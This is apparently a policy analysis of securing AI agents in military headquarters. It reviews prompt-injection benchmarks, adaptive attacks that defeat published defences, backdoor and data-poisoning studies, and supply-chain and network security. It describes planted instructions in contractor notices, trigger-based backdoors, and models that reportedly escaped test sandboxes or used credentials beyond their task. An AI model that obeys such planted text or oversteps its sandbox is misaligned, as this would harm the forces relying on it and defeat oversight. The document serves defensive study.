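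Benchmark scores also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The Fable 5.1 system card, which used nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, reported 4.8 percent for the same model. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were active during the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

An agent's resistance to hostile content also depends on how it receives that content. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical screen, the attack success rate was 17.8 percent on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks but 3.77 percent of those hidden in material it processed, according to TechRepublic's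 *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A headquarters would therefore have to test the planning agent with its own software, databases and report formats.

### Attackers who practise

A fixed benchmark contains attacks that worked on other systems. Gray Swan built a program to imitate an attacker who learns, improving its attacks through repeated trials. It trained the latest version on 40 coding scenarios and then allowed it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports these results for models with extended reasoning on. The filter is separate software that checks incoming material for planted instructions.

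| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no filter | Attempts that succeeded, with filter | Scenarios broken at least once, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 13% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 34% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 18% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 16% | 35 of 40 |

The filter cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to a fifth, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 38 scenarios without the filter and in 36 with it.

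Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic screens requests to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking, and passes suspicious ones to the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The screening may have removed some of the more dangerous requests, so this result does not cleanly measure Fable 5.1 alone. For a cyberworthiness finding, the relevant system is in any case the one in service, including any fallback. The safeguard against misuse had weakened the defence against injection, and testing the two models separately would not have revealed this.

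Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This reassurance applies less to the planning agent than to a private user's inbox. A hostile intelligence service can't see the agent's drafts from outside the headquarters, but it can rent or download a commercial model, build an imitation of a supply headquarters and practise on it in private. Zou and colleagues found that successful attacks often transferred to other models and tasks. Keeping the headquarters' configuration secret would make the rehearsal less accurate, but that is hard to do for years. The low benchmark rates seem a fair guide to opportunistic attacks, but officials should expect rates closer to those in the table from a prepared state.

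### What training and filters can guarantee

Many published defences that looked almost perfect have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, most defences failed more than 90 percent of the time.

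The simplest defences added text to the model's input, such as a repeat of the user's request after the untrusted material. Two of these let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's standard attacks but more than 95 percent of attacks adapted to the defence. Training a model to resist planted instructions worked no better. Meta SecAlign, which was trained this way, let through 2 percent of the standard attacks and 96 percent of the adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, in which training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones.

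Much of the hostile text that got past the filters looked like ordinary office procedure, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also have blocked legitimate messages. Three of the four filters missed more than 90 percent of adapted attacks, and the fourth missed 71 percent. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. A supply headquarters would face the same trade-off, because real delivery notices are full of instructions about where to unload and whom to call.

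Other defences relied on a secret, such as a hidden test phrase that reveals whether incoming text has diverted the model. Attacks on one of these succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker did not know about the defence and 95 percent when the attacker did. In a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while a group of human testers eventually succeeded in every case.

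Nasr and colleagues conclude that passing a test does not prove a defence secure. They still recommend filters as one layer because they stop unsophisticated attacks with few resources. Newer products that combine layers do better. Anthropic combines a filter on incoming material with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. In 110 browser scenarios, the pair reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64 percent of attempts to none. But testers had developed those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new safeguards. Both layers also depend on learned judgements about text or actions, so the result supports an estimate of how often attacks of that kind succeed but does not guarantee that they will fail.

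### Limits enforced outside the model

The remaining defences are designed on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes succeed, and they limit what an agent can do when it does. The oldest is least privilege, the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. The software that runs an agent's tools enforces this rule by checking each request from the model against a list of permitted actions. It refuses any request that isn't on the list, however persuasive the text that prompted it.

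*CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, lists several systems that researchers have built to limit what agents can do. Progent lets an administrator write detailed rules for each tool. For example, the rules could let a planning agent read ammunition stocks while it drafts an ammunition order, but not the personnel files in the same database. IsolateGPT runs untrusted add-ons in separate compartments. FIDES labels data as it moves through the agent, so software can treat a figure from a contractor differently from one a quartermaster entered.

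CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, goes further by splitting the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this design. The first model sees the officer's request but none of the incoming reports, and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the reports but has no tools. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every use of a tool.

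For the ammunition order, the first model might write a plan with four steps: get the stock level at the forward depot, extract the quantity from the contractor's delivery notice, find a route, and draft an order for the shortfall. The second model then reads the notice, including the planted sentence about the bridge. At worst it returns a false quantity, because a quantity is all it can return. It can't add a step, query another database or change the route. The administrators could also add a rule that no text from a contractor may set an order's destination.

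On AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks and attacks, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections and completed a comparable share of the tasks. That result alone is weak evidence, because Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had also done well on AgentDojo. CaMeL's design is stronger evidence, because hostile text cannot reach the part of the system that chooses actions.

Testers can't fully verify that a model will not obey planted instructions, because they can try only a sample of the texts an enemy could write. Limits on what the agent can do are easier to verify. For example, a modest amount of conventional code can enforce a rule that the agent may read only three specified databases and send nothing outside the headquarters, whatever a report contains. Engineers can inspect that code, test its rules exhaustively in some cases, and patch any faults they find. An attacker can't get around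 the rule by rewording a planted instruction, though it still depends on correct configuration and on the security of the servers.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that they do not support broad claims about an agent's overall behavior. Once the methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as those about constraints that software enforces while the agent runs.

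Such constraints limit the harm but do not remove it. CaMeL would not stop a notice that falsely reports 900 shells delivered instead of 90. The agent would carry out the right task with the wrong figure and order too few. The headquarters could require software to compare the notice with the receiving unit's count before the agent uses it. Databases inside the network can also contain hostile text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of several agents working together, the attacker's text is in a database that one agent queries on behalf of another. Similarly, if the stock system copies contractors' remarks into a comments field, the planning agent has to treat that field as untrusted.

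### What the limits cost

An agent that fixes its plan before reading the reports cannot respond freely to what they contain. Suppose a unit writes that the forward depot has flooded and it is moving its stores to a nearby school. A human planner would change the destination at once. Under the rules above, the agent would either draft an order with the flooded depot as the destination or stop and ask the officer to begin again. The restriction blocks genuine diversions as well as false ones, because the software can't tell them apart.

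Someone must also write the rules and keep them current. If they are too strict, the agent refuses legitimate orders, and a busy staff will press for exceptions. If an administrator makes those exceptions permanent, the agent may regain most of the access that the designers removed, and the evidence for the original claim no longer applies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a successor to CaMeL, predicts smaller losses in usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code, since a better planner can foresee more contingencies, such as a flooded depot, and include a safe branch for each.

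A fixed plan limits some tasks more than others. It suits most supply planning, which follows a regular pattern with known inputs and a standard form of order. It would limit an intelligence analyst much more, because the analyst follows leads from one document to the next. For that work, the headquarters could let the agent read widely but give it no means of acting. A planted instruction could then distort the analysis but could not make the agent issue an order or send a file elsewhere.

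### Human approval

Approval by an officer is also a limit outside the model, if the software cannot issue an order without it. Requiring approval lets the headquarters control whether an order goes out, but the approval is weaker evidence that the order is sound. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected left no sign in the agent's final answer, and the researchers considered the full record of an agent's actions too long and complex for most users to check. Richard and colleagues likewise warn that an operator's presence does not prove effective oversight.

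Frequent requests make the problem worse. If an officer receives 200 drafts a day and spends two minutes on each, approving them takes six hours and forty minutes. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that constant requests for confirmation can tire people and make them less attentive. Its solution is to let the agent work freely within limits that infrastructure enforces, and to have it ask for approval less often.

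Software could reject any draft from the planning agent that has an unknown destination or an impossible quantity before an officer sees it. Routine database queries would need no approval. Both measures would give the officer more time for the orders that matter. The screen could also show the route database's entry for the bridge beside the contractor's statement, so the officer in the earlier example would at least have seen the contradiction.

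### When no attacker is involved

An agent can also exceed its limits while pursuing the task its user gave it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which the company's models entered real organisations' systems during security tests, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, and it believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

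Two other incidents complicate that conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. There was no barrier to misconfigure, so the testers were relying on the model to stay within its task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment. A barrier outside the model is software too, and a capable agent may find a flaw in it, but engineers can patch the flaw and confirm the repair.

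Newer models stay within bounds more often. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39 percent of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI ran its own test of whether a model goes beyond an authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

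Neither company treats such figures as a substitute for barriers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Mythos 5.2 also flagged suspected tests more often than earlier models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic tells people who deploy its agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame.

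The same guidance notes that permission to connect to a network address covers everything the agent can do there, not only the operation its owner intended. If the headquarters connects the planning agent to an allied server to read fuel returns, the agent can still alter them even if it is told only to read. To prevent this, the allied administrators would have to give the agent an account without write permission.

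## Showing that the model and its data have not been tampered with

Tests of how well a model resists hostile reports assume that nobody has tampered with the model itself. The integrity claim covers that assumption. A headquarters can show fairly easily that a model file has not changed since the supplier released it, but it has no comparable way to show that the file contained no hidden behaviour at release.

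### From training data to updates

In pre-training, the developer adjusts a language model's weights until the model predicts a very large collection of text well. Much of this text is copied from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. The developer then packages the weights in files. The headquarters installs the files, or connects to a server that holds them, and gives the agent reference documents such as road surveys and supply manuals. The agent receives updates for as long as it is in service.

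| Step | Who could interfere | What the headquarters can check | What it takes on the supplier's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who can publish or edit text on the web | Almost nothing, unless the supplier opens its records | Where the text came from and how the supplier filtered it |
| Pre-training | The developer's staff, or intruders on its computers | Almost nothing | That the stated data and code produced these weights |
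| Fine-tuning | Contractors who write examples, or the developer's staff | Any examples that the headquarters adds itself | The content of the supplier's own examples |
| Packaged files | Intruders at the supplier or at a download site | The files' fingerprints and signatures | That the supplier signed the right files |
| Reference documents | Anyone who can write to a source | Who wrote each entry, and whether a second source agrees | The accuracy of any data it buys |
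| Updates | Everyone listed above | Signatures, and the results of repeated tests | What changed and why |

The earliest steps are the hardest to check, and an attacker can alter training data without breaking into any system. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of one widely used training collection.

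Propagandists already seem to be trying something similar. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts, as part of a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. Popular chatbots have cited sites linked to the network, but they may have found those sites through live web searches, so the citations do not show that the propaganda altered any model's weights.

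Model files also pass through other companies' systems. Many developers publish models on Hugging Face, a public sharing site. AI agents breached its infrastructure in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). The article doesn't mention any altered model files, but a headquarters that downloads a model from such a site should get the file's fingerprint from the developer by a separate route.

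The headquarters has the most control over its reference documents. A false weight limit for a bridge in the road survey would affect every order that used the survey until someone corrected it, whereas a false delivery notice might affect only one order. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that military AI becomes more useful but also more exposed as it takes in more data, which encourages forces to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public information. In one case, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both kinds of data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

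The account does not attribute that error to poisoning. But an enemy who could cause such an error deliberately might provoke a crisis between two other countries, and investigators would struggle to tell the attack from an ordinary mistake. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI may affect escalation and attribution.

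An update can reintroduce any of these risks. In 2020, attackers corrupted an update to widely used SolarWinds software and compromised thousands of federal and commercial networks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026) recounts. The headquarters could also introduce poisoned data itself by retraining the agent on recent reports. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes "boiling frog" attacks on software that learns from live data what normal activity looks like. The attacker changes the data so gradually that no single change raises an alarm. If a unit's reported fuel needs crept up by 1 percent a month, after two years the agent would be planning for 27 percent too much fuel.

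### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by making the same kind of text always follow a rare phrase in the training data. The model learns to connect the two, and the phrase becomes the backdoor's trigger. Ordinary text does little to weaken the connection, because the phrase hardly ever appears in it.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred fragments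 of gibberish.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. If the Wikipedia estimate is right, an attacker could poison a share more than a thousand times as large as that 0.00016 percent.

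In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the trigger worked. The poisoned model did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests of ability, so a buyer would not have detected the poisoning from those tests.

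ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model of any size goes beyond the evidence. The pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

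Both of these pre-training backdoors had simple, obvious effects. A backdoor that made the planning agent underestimate fuel for one particular operation would be subtler, and might need more documents or better ones. The number needed to compromise a frontier model in this way is unknown. But a supplier can no longer argue that its model is safe because poisoned documents would be a tiny fraction of the training data.

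### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Ordinary tests sample the situations in which the headquarters expects to use the agent. If the agent makes a certain mistake once in every thousand orders, a few thousand trials will probably reveal it. But a backdoor might stay inactive through any number of trials, then work almost every time the attacker supplies the trigger. Passing 3,000 tests is therefore no evidence that the agent has no backdoor, unless one of the tests happened to contain the trigger.

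Testers cannot try every possible trigger. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion phrases, and testing 1,000 of them a second would take about 32 years. The trigger might also be a date format or a combination of unit names. A National Academies committee studying tests for the US Air Force called it "intractable to test against all possible triggers" in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). Attackers also have techniques for hiding triggers from people and software.

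The committee's main advice was to make poisoning difficult by protecting the data and the computers that hold it. As a fallback, it proposed software that monitors the AI's performance in service and responds if it drops. Testers can simulate a backdoor attack to check whether the monitor detects it. The committee intended the monitor for attacks that degrade overall performance. It could miss a backdoor that altered a single supply order on the morning of an offensive, because that would barely change the average.

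### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Suppose the headquarters wants to fine-tune the agent on past supply orders, some of which come from a contractor. An engineer might check the contractor's examples by training a trial model on them alone before adding them to the rest. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that this check can miss a backdoor, because poisoned examples that have little effect alone can create one when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

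Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers instructed one copy to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all containing only numbers. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then repeated the fine-tuning with the same 5,000 lists and 100,000 more that the original model had written for other users. This time the copy responded in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

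The experiment depends on an effect that earlier researchers found, in which a model picks up a habit from a related model's output even when the output does not show the habit. Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists help training link the habit to the name. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so either could account for the German. Training tends to link it to the task, which is more prominent, but the clean lists contain the task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation.

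They express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the habit that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3 percent without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching examples (q = 1) raises it to 76 percent, while adding unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 3 percent. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the formula explains the pattern but cannot predict the risk to a particular system.

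The researchers found the same effect with images. They trained a small program to read handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The program then misread 9.8 percent of patched images of other digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the share rose to 60.5 percent. An enemy might try the same thing against a target recogniser, using a painted mark on a vehicle instead of the patch.

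In another experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of cheating on a grading test, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. When that instruction was present, it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time. When clean examples made up 80 percent of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary instruction it was 4.5 percent, close to the rate before training, so a tester using ordinary instructions would have seen almost no change.

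Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and did not test pre-training. They also cite other researchers' experiments in which clean data weakened the poison. In the number experiment, general instruction data produced no German, so the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. A headquarters could easily meet this condition by accident, because its own orders and the contractor's probably follow the same form.

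The engineer should therefore test the model after training it on the full mixture, though this may not reveal the trigger. Removing the names from the number lists eliminated the effect, and Clarke and colleagues suggest also removing anything else that identifies an example's source, such as a distinctive template, but they have not tested this. Screening the examples for harmful content is not enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training data can pass such screening.

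### Fingerprints, signatures and records

A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from its contents. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. To sign a file, the supplier combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The headquarters can repeat this check whenever it loads the model.

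A valid signature is strong evidence that nobody altered the file on a download site or in transit, but it provides no evidence about what happened before the file was signed.

Records can cover some of those earlier steps. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, signed the "Accelerated Mission Software" instruction on 31 August 2026. The instruction requires a verifiable history of where software came from and how its developers built it, with a chain of custody for each component. Before using a third party's component, officials must consider how trustworthy its source is, whether its releases are signed, and whether an adversary might own, fund, contribute to or control the project.

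The instruction also covers whether a component supports reproducible builds, which let an independent engineer turn the source code into an identical copy of the finished program. This is a good way to detect tampering in ordinary software. For a large model, the engineer would need all the training data and would have to repeat the pre-training at enormous cost. Even then, small differences in the order of calculations could produce different weights.

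The instruction requires development teams to keep a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that they use "to generate or test software". This would cover an AI coding tool that wrote part of the planning agent's software, but it may not cover the model inside the agent, which the instruction's other duties on AI may not cover either. The headquarters could still require the supplier, in the contract, to provide the same record for that model.

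A record of the datasets used to train each model helps officials respond to data poisoning, although it does not reveal the poisoning itself. If researchers later discovered that someone had poisoned a public dataset, officials could quickly identify the models trained on it. Without the record, they would have to ask every supplier, and some might not know. In 2020, Shipp and colleagues urged defence organisations to consider the source and chain of custody of their data and its labels.

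### Scanning for backdoors

Scanning tools search for backdoors whose triggers are unknown. Some search for a short input that sharply changes the model's output across many unrelated requests. Others look for unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations. Both are better at finding a trigger that always produces gibberish than one that slightly lowers a fuel estimate in a few situations. If a scan finds a working trigger, the headquarters has good reason to reject the model, but a scan that finds nothing does not rule out a backdoor, since there may be one of a kind the tool cannot detect.

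American research agencies have funded work on such attacks for years. Shipp and colleagues list Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, run by its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. In 2025 DARPA began another programme, SABER, to develop a red team for AI systems used on the battlefield. Such a team can try likely triggers and look for weak points in the supply chain, but searching a trillion phrases is as hard for it as for other testers.

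Shipp and colleagues also complained that most research concentrated on the model and neglected the steps before and after it. Many defences that worked well on images had limited success in network security. A scanner's record on image recognisers may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a language model.

No scan can rule out a backdoor, so the headquarters also needs limits that conventional software enforces, which apply regardless of what the model's weights contain. CaMeL, which keeps incoming reports away from the model that writes the plan, protects less against a backdoor than against planted instructions, because the officer's own request could contain the trigger, such as the name of an operation.

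### Closed and open-weight models

The supplier of a closed model keeps the weights secret, and the headquarters usually accesses the model through a server. The headquarters can test the model's output but cannot scan the weights, and it relies on the supplier to say which version is running. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so the headquarters can check their hashes, scan the weights and run the same version for years on an isolated network.

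However, open weights seldom come with the training data, so the buyer may know no more about the first steps than the buyer of a closed model. Scanning the weights can't make up for this, because a scan can miss so much. The supplier's identity and records therefore matter at least as much as access to the weights. A supplier under contract can show its training records to cleared inspectors and pay a penalty if they prove false, whereas an anonymous group that posts a model online offers neither assurance. A buyer would be in the strongest position with both the weights and a supplier willing to open its records.

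Chinese open-weight models make this choice harder. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on their use by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the companies chose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

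The case for a ban in military systems is that a rival government could pressure the people who carry out the steps that no buyer can check. This concern applies even if no one has found a backdoor. It differs from the reason for the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which arose from a dispute over terms of use. Isolating the network would stop the model from sending data to China, but it would not disable a backdoor, because the trigger could arrive in a contractor's delivery notice.

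A developer's nationality is still only part of the evidence for integrity, and it does little to predict a model's resistance to attack. American developers also train on web text that anyone can poison. On Gray Swan's public tracker, Nvidia's open-weight model followed planted instructions more often than the model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer. Banning Chinese models would remove one important source of risk but would not justify lighter testing of the models that remain.

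The ban would also be difficult to enforce without good records. An American company can fine-tune a Chinese model and sell the result under its own name. Fine-tuning changes the file's hash, so checking it against a list of banned files would not identify the model. Officials would have to require the supplier to name the model it started from, and the supplier would have to know. If a coding tool based on a Chinese model had written the planning agent's software, the department's record of models would help only if it named the original model as well as the product.

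## Securing the platform, the model weights and classified data

An enemy who steals a planner's password could read the planning agent's draft orders or change the stock figures before the agent uses them. Neither attack requires a backdoor or a planted instruction. The platform claim covers attacks like these on the servers, accounts and network around a model. Most of the weaknesses are familiar from ordinary computing, but a force can easily neglect them while it concentrates on the AI.

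### The US Army's battlefield network

The best-documented example is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which the US Army is developing to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data and applications. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes AI tools on the network for recognising targets, predicting supply needs and planning missions. In July 2025, the Army awarded nearly $100 million to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype for a whole division. Anduril's partners included Microsoft and the data analytics company Palantir.

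On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, listed its weaknesses in an internal memo. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system did not log what users did, and it hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Chiulli thought an adversary might well gain lasting, undetected access, and concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk".

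The vulnerability counts are hard to interpret because a code scanner flags every flaw it recognises, including many that an attacker cannot reach. An application with 200 unassessed flaws may be safer than one with a single serious flaw on its login page. The open access was probably the worse problem, because one stolen account would have exposed everything. Without logs, the Army would also have struggled to detect the theft or work out what the thief had read.

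An AI agent on such a network would make both problems worse. Administrators cannot apply least privilege on a platform that gives every user the same access, so if the planning agent ran under a clerk's account, it could search intelligence files that the clerk had no clearance to see. An enemy could make it do so with a planted instruction, and investigators would have no record of which files it had opened.

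Breaking Defense's *Here's how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* (2025) reported that parts of the 4th Infantry Division deployed in Korea, the Middle East and on the southern US border had already begun receiving equipment and logins for the prototype. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, hoped to use operational data from the border to train AI models. An Anduril executive told the publication that the company was treating the prototype as a production system, regardless of what the contract called it.

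### Replies and fixes

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Chiulli could still be right, because the memo concerned the assembled system, including other companies' applications. Even if each supplier's component is sound, nobody might be controlling who can see what across the whole system.

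Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had addressed the issues immediately, according to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025). In an interview on 3 October, he said that many fixes had taken days or weeks and that he believed one application still had vulnerabilities, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025).

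Army officials also said the fixes had allowed an exercise to begin on schedule on 15 September, ten days after the memo, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. Soldiers used the prototype there to direct live howitzer fire. Ten days may be long enough to restrict accounts and patch the worst flaws, but confirming in that time that nobody had already broken in is much harder, particularly when the system had kept no logs.

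Chiulli had also criticised how the Army was managing the work. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes a complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. Patching individual applications would not solve that problem, but the Army appears to have changed its procedures since. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026, every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the operational environment. Security teams kept scanning applications after that. The Army had also excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements.

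An early version of the Army's tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors replace this with a single login and further checks that run in the background. Soldiers are less likely to try to bypass a login they can manage, but those checks now have to detect when an enemy picks up a tablet that is already logged in.

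### Later tests and wider use

In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software as the basis for NGC2's common data layer, which supplies the same data to every application. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reported that Palantir would remain a partner. Lockheed Martin, which had been building a parallel version for the 25th Infantry Division, would help deploy Anduril's data layer there. A common layer gives the Army one place to enforce access rules and correct faults, but a serious flaw in Lattice could affect every division that uses it.

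Little public evidence shows how well the newer version resists attack. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes the Army's evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026. The evaluators were positive about the technology but left for later events both a review of system vulnerabilities and a profile of how well the system would survive emerging threats.

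One such event was Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado in May. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) reported that eleven cyber red-team units searched for gaps in the network and spoofed Wi-Fi passwords. Officers publicly discussed lessons about radio jamming, but not how far the cyber teams got. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reported that soldiers at a larger test in the Mojave Desert in July complained of overheating hardware, unreliable connections and missing data.

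Axios reported that during recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This is evidence that the monitoring can isolate an application quickly, although the alarm may have been false. The same monitoring might not detect a redirected planning agent that made only permitted database queries.

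On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force, while Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). By September, III Armored Corps was receiving the baseline version (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). The Army may hold classified red-team results that justify this expansion. The public record shows that the Army corrected its procedures after the memo, but not what an attacker could now do.

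### Retrieving secrets under access rules

NGC2 is valuable largely because it brings scattered data together. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey describes a plan to aggregate the Army's data in one protected place and run AI on it. An enemy who broke in would find all that data in one place. Even without a break-in, a model that draws on all of it could reveal information to users who lack the clearance to see it.

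Access to classified data is easier to control with retrieval. If a transport clerk asks the planning agent why a depot is short of fuel, software searches the document store, discards anything the clerk is not authorised to read, and gives the model the remaining passages to answer from. The model's weights do not change, so the passages do not carry over to the next user's question. If the shortage is explained by a secret operations plan that the clerk is not authorised to read, the model never receives the plan and cannot reveal it.

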